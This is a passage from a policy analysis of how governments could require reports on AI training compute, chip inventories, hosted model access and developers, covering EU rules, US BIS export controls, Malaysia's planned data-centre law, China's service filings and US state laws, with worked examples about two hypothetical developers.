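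The provider (the company that offers the model in the EU) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, so a notification can be due before the model has been trained. Whether the duty applies to a model that the developer keeps for itself is still open to dispute.

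The threshold creates a presumption, which a provider can contest in its notification by arguing that its model, exceptionally, doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, such as benchmark results and number of users. The American proposal had no comparable way to cover a strong model trained with little compute, though BIS could have changed the threshold.

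The Commission's rules for counting compute matter more here than they would for a simple register, because they determine which providers have to assess and reduce a model's risks. A provider has to keep counting the compute it uses on a model after the first release. If it trains a model with 8×10²⁴ FLOP and later uses another 3×10²⁴ to teach it to reason, the total reaches 1.1×10²⁵ and the provider has to notify the Commission, even if customers have been using the model for a year.

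Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model wrote, can also add a lot to the compute total. E's distillation added only 2% to its total because E collected 50 billion tokens. A developer that had a model of D's size write 10 trillion tokens would use 2×10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold, before training anything on them.

When one company modifies a model that another built, the guidelines generally treat the second company as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This handles private changes to a public model better than the Chinese parameter test, which a very large model would still meet after a trivial change. But a firm that licensed D's weights could use up to 6.7×10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model, more than six times the threshold for a new one, and have no duty to notify the Commission. If D keeps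 its training compute secret and the firm can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is a much stricter test.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mayer Brown puts the maximum penalty under the American proposal at a fine of $10,000 or a year in prison. The prison term might worry an executive, but the fine would be negligible for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

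### What states would declare under a treaty

Several groups have proposed treaties under which governments would report to one another. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Seven include a registry of where AI chips are, six would track chips from the factory, and five would require reports on what the chips are used for. States would declare most of their existing chips when they joined, and inspectors would then look for any they had left out.

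Belfield suggests a limited form of usage reporting, in which auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on whether chips were in use. These reports might come from sending randomly chosen chips a puzzle that a chip can solve in time only if it isn't running something else. The auditors would learn nothing about the computation itself, so this could reveal an undeclared training run without exposing anyone's data or code.

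Only four of the eight proposals contain compute thresholds. All four date from 2025 and are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. The table gives the figures Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with cluster speeds converted at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100.

| Proposal | Training compute: licensed or monitored from | Training compute: banned above | Cluster: licensed or monitored from | Cluster: banned above |
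|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |

The proposals' thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of a thousand, as do their thresholds for licensing or monitoring them. Miotti and colleagues would start requiring a licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit a run of that size. Aguirre would ban clusters at the size at which BIS only wanted to be notified. Much of the disagreement comes from the proposals' different aims. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely, and want a wide margin in case developers learn to do more with less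 compute.

A low threshold makes accurate declarations more important because outsiders are less able to find what a state leaves out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would still work at small sizes, but that finding hidden clusters becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s. A treaty with a 16-chip threshold would rely heavily on sales records, informants and the honesty of its members.

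### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Malaysia has become a test of whether a government can count chips in data centres that mostly serve foreigners. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. But Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Since July 2025, anyone sending American AI chips out of the country has needed a permit.

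On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose information including their electricity use and the number of GPUs (the chips most used for AI) they import. Companies applying to build a data centre would also have to name its operator and location, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His stated aim was to make sure restricted chips stay in Malaysia, and the plan does not cover what the chips compute.

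Collecting both chip counts and electricity use makes sense for that purpose. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s running at full load draw about 10 megawatts. If a data centre has imported that many and draws only 2 megawatts, either most of the chips are idle or some have been moved elsewhere. Electricity use can't replace the chip count, though. Tom's Hardware, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), considers it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. It also points out that the minister didn't say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers.

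The plan soon became narrower. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that operators will have to declare only GPUs subject to American export controls. That suits a government under pressure from Washington, but it would leave gaps in any inventory of computing power. The gaps would widen if operators bought more Chinese chips. The Digital Ministry expects to put its data-centre bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

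The trade ministry also admitted it didn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the paper that this was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. Some operators may not know who the users are. A colocation company provides the building, power and cooling, while its tenants bring their own chips, which they may rent to others. A useful law would therefore have to apply to tenants as well as building owners.

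### Burden, secrecy and foreign training

The largest developers would have a weak case for objecting that reporting takes time away from engineering. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $200 an hour for staff, the reports would cost D about $67,000 a year. By comparison, D's training run used about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost $278 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

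The objection gets stronger as thresholds fall. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many of these contain no AI chips, but their owners would still have to find out whether the rule applied to them, and officials would have to follow up with those who didn't respond. Under a sensible rule, small operators would report little more than a chip count and an address, and only the few largest would answer detailed questions.

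Keeping the reported information secret is a more serious concern. If the American rule had taken effect, one agency would have held the locations of the country's largest clusters, descriptions of how each developer guards its weights, and test results showing which models could help someone build a weapon. Few targets would have been more valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

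The Defense Production Act gives companies some protection by forbidding officials to publish what companies submit unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. This protects a company from its competitors but does not stop hackers. The authority would protect companies better by holding less information. It needs to keep the size and date of a training run on file, but its inspectors could read the security plans at the company's offices and leave them there. The two-step American design would have allowed this, because only the short first notice had to arrive by email and BIS could decide how to collect the rest.

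Companies may also worry about what a government will do with the reports. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* points out that the proposed American reports would have given Washington advance notice of activities it might want to keep from China. A developer that expects its filing to lead to an export ban has some reason to underestimate its training compute. Penalties for false reports help, as does a chip count that officials can compare with the estimate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked for such a count in its comments on the proposal. Chaudhry (2024) recommended a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel through which AI companies' workers could tell the government what they know.

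The hardest objection to answer is that a domestic rule doesn't apply to foreign companies training abroad, though a government can extend its reach. The 2024 BIS proposal would have covered the foreign branches of American companies, but probably not subsidiaries formed under foreign law. The EU covers anyone who offers a model on its market, wherever they trained it. Belfield describes requirements for American cloud companies to report large jobs they run for foreigners. This would fill a gap in the BIS proposal, under which a foreign company renting a cluster in Texas wouldn't itself have had to report.

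The United States can also use its position as the source of most advanced chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply companies in China with significant computing power from American chips. Applicants will presumably have to tell Washington about their customers, although this is a licensing rule rather than a reporting rule.

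None of these measures covers a foreign developer that trains on its own country's chips and keeps the model in that country. To learn about such a developer, a government needs either its intelligence services or an agreement under which the other country shares its reports. A domestic reporting rule at least gives the government reports of its own to share in return.

### The records on D and E

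If D's home country had adopted the American proposal, officials would have known about the planned run months before it started. They would have asked how D protected the weights, and probably about the copy on D's foreign cloud, since they had to ask who possessed the weights. It is less certain that they would have seen the most useful test results, because D would have tested its model most thoroughly after the run, during the five months of internal use. Under the preamble, D would have had to report any changes since its last filing, but the operative text required only a statement that it had no new run or cluster to declare. D would not have had to file a notice for its API sales. If D offered the model in the EU, it would also have to notify the Commission, probably around the start of training.

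E would have nothing to report under either system. Its 5×10²⁴ FLOP is a twentieth of the American threshold and half of the European one, and its 700 chips are less than 1% of a reportable American cluster. The Commission could still designate E's model if it proved strong enough, but officials would first have to notice it, most likely after E had published the weights. If the country where E rents its chips had a law like Malaysia's, the data centre's total would include those 700 GPUs but wouldn't show that E was using them or what for.

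The treaty proposals conflict on how to treat E. Scher and colleagues would ban its training run, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow it. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence because of the number of chips, even though the run is below their threshold. Aguirre would not require one, because 700 chips is below his limit of 1,000. If E had trained the same model on 2,500 chips in 58 days, Aguirre would also have required a licence.

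## The case for reporting access through hosted services

A law like Malaysia's wouldn't show who was using E's rented chips, but the owner of the data centre has E's contract and bills E every month. A rule on hosted services would require both the data centre and D to report on their customers, using records like these.

The case for reporting hosted access starts from the fact that most people use advanced AI by sending requests over a network to someone else's machines. Few hold a model's weights, and fewer own a large cluster. Neither export registers nor chip inventories record who these remote users are. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of an American chip that a company has lawfully installed in an overseas data centre. A customer in a restricted country can log in and rent the chip without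 it ever being moved.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. The paper says this would increase the advanced computing power available to China by about 60%. If so, an inventory of the chips in China would leave out more than a third of that computing power.

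Sellers also already collect much of the information for billing. If a customer triples its use, its bill will be bigger next month, but the number of chips the owner declares will stay the same.

### Renting was not exporting

For most of the cloud industry's history, the United States did not treat selling computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley (2026), traces this position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which the agency reaffirmed in 2014. The provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, so export law had nothing to control. BIS similarly held that foreigners could use software on an American server without a licence, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code.

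This mattered little until BIS began to restrict AI chips. An October 2023 rule prohibited unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips appeared to be free to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore.

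In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for some hosted services. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Providers would have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign. They would also have had to tell the department within 15 days of learning about a deal that could let a foreigner train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

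The proposal's identity checks would have applied even to a foreign student renting one machine, but the provider would have kept most of those records itself and reported to the government only on large training runs. The department does not appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks were also based on an order he had signed in January 2021.

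Congress has taken up the question through export law. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote access to controlled items, and the House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate hasn't passed it, and WilmerHale wrote in November that it had not become law. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

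The House and Senate texts differ over what counts as access. Cloud companies sell infrastructure (bare machines), platforms (managed systems on which a customer can train a model without running the machines itself) and finished software. IAPS explains that the Senate text covers only infrastructure, so a company could avoid it by training the same model on a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding platforms. The House text also appears to include software, which would probably give BIS authority over access to hosted models. A reporting rule should probably cover platforms too, because platform operators know more about what their customers are doing than companies that rent out bare machines.

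### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary in Singapore counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

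The rule also applies to chips that arrived long ago. If a data centre in Japan starts renting that much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, which needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, this holds even if the present owner had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

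An owner can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing over several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity at "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital.

But the rule adds up capacity by seller, not by customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres without its rentals pushing any of them over the threshold. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 3,500 chips, but the company could still use the chips to run models or train several smaller ones. A register organised by customer would show the total.

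### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,832 (989.5 × 16). In 8-bit arithmetic it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. By using TPP, BIS has avoided the ambiguity over number formats in its 2024 cluster threshold.

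The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. National Law Review puts the equivalent at 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five racks of 72. The threshold is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a licence.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s deliver in a year

$$758 \times 0.99\times10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 9.5\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

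A company renting exactly at the threshold would therefore need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the American proposal and the Chinese draft. It would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's 10²⁵.

The threshold looks more reasonable for running models, which BIS also wants to restrict. A model with 95 billion active parameters, like the largest Qwen model that the Chinese parameter test covers, needs about 1.9×10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at 10% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would produce nearly 400,000 tokens per second. That is enough for about 8,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each, or for 8,000 automated agents searching for weaknesses in other people's software.

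However, the threshold measures speed and doesn't account for how long a rental lasts. A company exceeds it by renting 2,000 chips for a weekend but not by renting 700 for three years. A reporting rule could instead use chip-hours, which the data centre probably already lists on its invoices.

### Customer checks and what BIS receives

To show that it didn't know about a restricted customer, a chip supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to ask customers what they are training and to write audit rights into their contracts.

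The checks extend beyond the direct customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as explaining that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. A data centre may know nothing about its customers' clients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give it the right to find out.

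The rule requires a lot of information, but most of it stays with the companies. The table shows what reaches BIS. The entry for licence applications is an inference from what BIS would need to know to decide a case.

| Document | Who provides it | What BIS learns about the company renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Chip supplier or data centre | Presumably its identity and how much computing power it would get |
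| Report for a recommender system | Chip supplier | Its identity, its aggregate TPP and the checks performed |
| Monthly shipment report | Chip supplier | Little, unless the report names it as an end user |
| Records of customer checks | Chip supplier, if BIS asks | Its ownership, if the data centre found out |

The monthly reports cover chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments there now need a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the supplier has to report them. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), each report is due on the first business day of the following month and lists the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to build a good inventory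 of American companies' chips in the five countries, but they wouldn't show who rents the chips afterwards.

Recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, need no licence if the supplier files a report. Katten points out that BIS partly contradicts this exemption in its explanation of the rule, where it also says that data centres serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. The report form is the only one in the rule designed to inform BIS about computing power rented without a licence, and it covers the use that BIS considers least dangerous. It is still a good model for a general reporting rule because it requires very little beyond the customer, the amount and the checks.

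The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company therefore triggers a licence requirement if it rents 2,000 chips in Johor, but not if it rents them in Texas. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered the Texas rental, which is a good reason to revive it.

### Whether BIS has the authority

The main argument against the rule comes from BIS's earlier opinions. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier advice that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute.

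In BIS's defence, most of the rule controls chips, which export law plainly covers. The government may refuse to let a chip go to a buyer who will use it in a prohibited way, and renting it to a Chinese company is now a prohibited use. That argument works well for new shipments but is much weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and ships nothing when it signs up a new customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licences for these data centres would lift.

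BIS also claims that part of the restriction is old. It reads the October 2023 rule as having always applied to chips for a data centre if a restricted company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions has good reason to feel aggrieved and will probably hesitate to volunteer information.

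A rule that only required reporting would be easier to defend in the United States, where Congress can require American cloud companies to file reports, but no easier abroad. A Malaysian company that owns its chips has little reason to tell the American government about its customers unless it needs more chips, so the government's leverage depends on continued demand for American hardware.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

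The United States also briefly controlled access to hosted models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both use the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic lifted some of Fable 5's safeguards for Mythos 5.

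Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company that it needs a licence without writing a rule for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter came after an American company reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the model to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign person access to it.

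The department relied on two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

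Mayer Brown considers the use of both grounds novel. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person worldwide. The department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights formally remained in effect until November, though it was not enforced.) Treating API access as an export also conflicted with the opinions the cloud industry had relied on since 2009.

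IAPS quotes a passage in the letter about "sending or taking" the model out of the United States, and thinks it is unclear whether that includes using the model remotely while the weights stay in the country. Mayer Brown read the letter as covering API access, and Anthropic evidently did too.

The order applied inside the United States because American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. It also covered customers' foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach the order through software that called the model automatically, for example if a foreign programmer used an internal coding tool without knowing which model it ran on.

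Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disabled both models for every customer. It said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days the approved organisations could use Mythos 5, the less restricted version, while the public could use neither model. An Anthropic customer with employees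 in Canada had already sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Willison (2026) reproduces the announcement in which Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day.

A reporting rule would have done much less damage, because Anthropic could have kept the models running and filed its best estimate of who was using them. But that report might have contained little. If Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones overnight, it probably had no reliable record of their nationality and would have had to start collecting it from everyone before it could report it.

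The alarm began after someone outside the government tried to get past the safeguards and found a method that worked. It did not come from a customer list, but a list would have helped with the next step, working out who might already have exploited the method and whom to trust with continued access.

The closest thing to a report on hosted model access came from another developer. According to Mayer Brown, it announced, also on 26 June, that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. This is practical for a few dozen organisations in the first weeks after release, but it is little evidence of whether a developer could do the same for a public service.

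### Service filings in China

China has required developers to file information on some hosted AI services since 2023, but its rules cover the service, not its customers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

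Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, this includes most general chatbots. The administration publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and had listed 302 by the end of 2024. Apps that call a filed model through its API register with local offices through a lighter process, so officials can see which products depend on which model.

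The assessment does produce evidence from tests, which neither the export registration nor the American chip rule requires. But the tests mostly measure whether answers are acceptable, so a mediocre chatbot that refuses awkward questions would do well and a highly capable one might fail. A 2024 technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 questions on risks such as banned political content and discrimination, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

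The exemption for private use leaves a large gap. A Chinese company could train a model, use it for its own research for a year and then sell API access only to foreigners, apparently without filing anything under the Measures. The draft export catalogue would not fill the gap because it omits API access, so officials in Beijing would know less about the model than its foreign customers.

### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

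People type medical questions, legal drafts and trade secrets into hosted models, so a rule that gave officials access to what they type would be intolerable in many countries. Even a customer list can be sensitive if it shows, for example, which newspapers or opposition parties use a service. An authority interested in capability has little need for either. It could ask for the total number of users in each country, and for the names only of those whose use exceeds a high threshold.

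Banking offers a precedent. American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 but don't tell the government what the customer bought. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because banks file more than 20 million of these reports a year and officials can look closely at only a small share.

A threshold for API accounts would have to be high enough to avoid that. Suppose that a provider had to name any account using more than a billion tokens a month, which would cost about $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If E collected its 50 billion tokens over six months, it would use more than eight times the threshold each month. But it could stay below the threshold by splitting its usage evenly across nine accounts. Bank customers have long used the same method, and American law makes it a crime to split up transactions to avoid a report. A rule on AI services would need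 a similar prohibition, as well as customer checks good enough to connect the accounts.

Compliance should cost less for hosted compute, because data centres have fewer customers and larger contracts. Checking who ultimately owns each customer still takes work, and a small operator may have to hire someone to do it. Limiting reports to rentals above a set number of chip-hours would exempt most small customers from these checks.

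Some customers would go elsewhere. The American rule on hosted compute applies to American chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by moving from Malaysia to Brazil, but can by using Chinese chips. Someone who doesn't want to appear on a provider's list of model users can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do this, so the records would gradually become less useful for finding them. A reporting duty would at least drive away fewer ordinary customers than a licence requirement, and far fewer than a sudden shutdown like the one in June.

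The more basic weakness is that a rule on customers would have produced no record of D's five months of internal use, because a provider isn't its own customer. A drafter could require D to list itself, with the number of employees and automated agents using each model and how much computing power they use. The June order shows that a rule on access can apply to a developer's own staff, though it covered only foreign staff. But a rule that made D report on itself before it had any customers would effectively be a rule on developers.

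Reports on hosted models also need to describe what the customer can get the model to do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights but different names and safeguards. If a report listed only "the model" as what a bank in Toronto uses, officials would not know whether the bank has the version that refuses to write attack software.

### What the sellers would report about D and E

D trained its model on its own cluster, so no data centre would report it as a customer. D would first report after API sales began, about seven months after training started. Officials would learn the product's name, its users' countries and the names of its heaviest customers, but not how much compute D used or how the unfiltered version performs. They would learn of D's copy of the weights abroad only if D had to state on the form where the model runs.

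Reporting hosted access is the first rule considered so far that would reveal E without a very low compute threshold. If E used a single account, D would report a customer that had bought 50 billion tokens. The data centre would report a tenant that had used 700 chips for 207 days, or about 3.5 million chip-hours. An authority that received both reports would have good reason to suspect distillation.

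The November 2026 rule would probably not cover E. E's 700 chips come to 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold, and the rule applies only if E or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, or if E is working for a company that is. The result could also depend on the data centre's other tenants. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests adding their access together, whereas Katten's summary refers to a single company. If BIS adds the access together, another Chinese tenant with 58 chips would be enough to put the data centre over the threshold.

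A restricted company that trained the same model on 2,500 chips in 58 days would have used 39.6 million TPP, and its data centre would have needed a licence.

Once E publishes its weights, it has no customers to report.

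## The case for reporting by developer, tested capability or incident

Weights, compute and access are all indirect measures of capability, so an authority that collected export filings, chip counts and customer lists would still have to guess how capable the models are. Some critics therefore want reporting rules based on something else, such as which company builds the models, how a model performs on a test, or an incident in which a model has already done something wrong.

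Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but necessary, and ask lawmakers to say what outcome they want before designing one. They list disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate interventions, so a government could use a different threshold for each. A threshold that works well for deciding who files a quarterly report may work badly for deciding who reports an accident.

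### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They compare AI with banking and medicine. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight because of a problem elsewhere in the bank, so American law regulates many banks as whole organisations. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug riskier, so the law can regulate the drug itself. They think an AI developer is more like a bank, because its products change constantly and their safety depends on how the company runs them.

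One proposal's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a company could be covered before it has trained anything.

Reporting by developer avoids much of the work of defining which models count. Suppose a model above a compute threshold does most of the research that leads to a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train another model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should count, and how the answer should change, if at all, when human researchers also contributed. States that adopt a compute rule have to answer these questions, and they may answer differently. They can avoid the questions with a rule that covers the company, because both models belong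 to the same company.

Such a rule also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage models, and nobody wants a filing for every tweak. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report between those regular reports if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whatever it called that decision.

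Some risks extend beyond any single model. A developer might have a highly capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains some. Neither may be alarming alone, but someone with access to both could use them together. A thief might also steal a training method without taking any weights. An authority that receives reports about the developer might learn of both problems.

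The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields, for example by treating companies under common control as one. They add that so few firms can claim to be at the frontier that such a split would be easy to notice. This seems right for American firms with audited accounts, but a regulator would find it much harder to reconstruct a foreign laboratory's finances.

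Accounting could cause more trouble than fraud. D's training run cost about $278 million at the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Running its 100,000 chips all year would cost $1.75 billion at that price, so D would exceed $1 billion, before salaries, if research and training took up 57% of the cluster's time. But D owns its chips rather than renting them by the hour. It could count the full purchase price in the year it bought them or spread the cost over their working life, and the sample wording doesn't specify which.

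### What the states did

American states have mostly combined a compute threshold with a measure of the company's size. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that keeping a high compute threshold in the definition automatically exempts small developers.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has two tiers of developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or begins to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but only the large ones have to publish a safety framework and send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state.

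The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses developers' revenue instead of their spending and is much closer to California's law.

| Rule | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | None | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, spent or planned |
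| SB 53, full duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue |

Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated laws like these, which cover a developer because of a fact about one of its models and then extend the duties to the developer's other activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the usual drawbacks of counting compute.

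These laws impose the full duties only on developers that meet both tests, and the revenue test is the easier one to fall below. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. A company like that, or a laboratory funded by government grants, could train a very large model and still count as small in California. If D were a new company, it would have no revenue during its training run or its five months of internal use. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, even a very successful launch wouldn't make D "large" until the following January.

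Spending is a better measure than revenue because a developer must spend money to train a large model but may not have any revenue. However, companies already calculate revenue for tax and investors, and lawmakers who mainly want to spare start-ups may prefer it.

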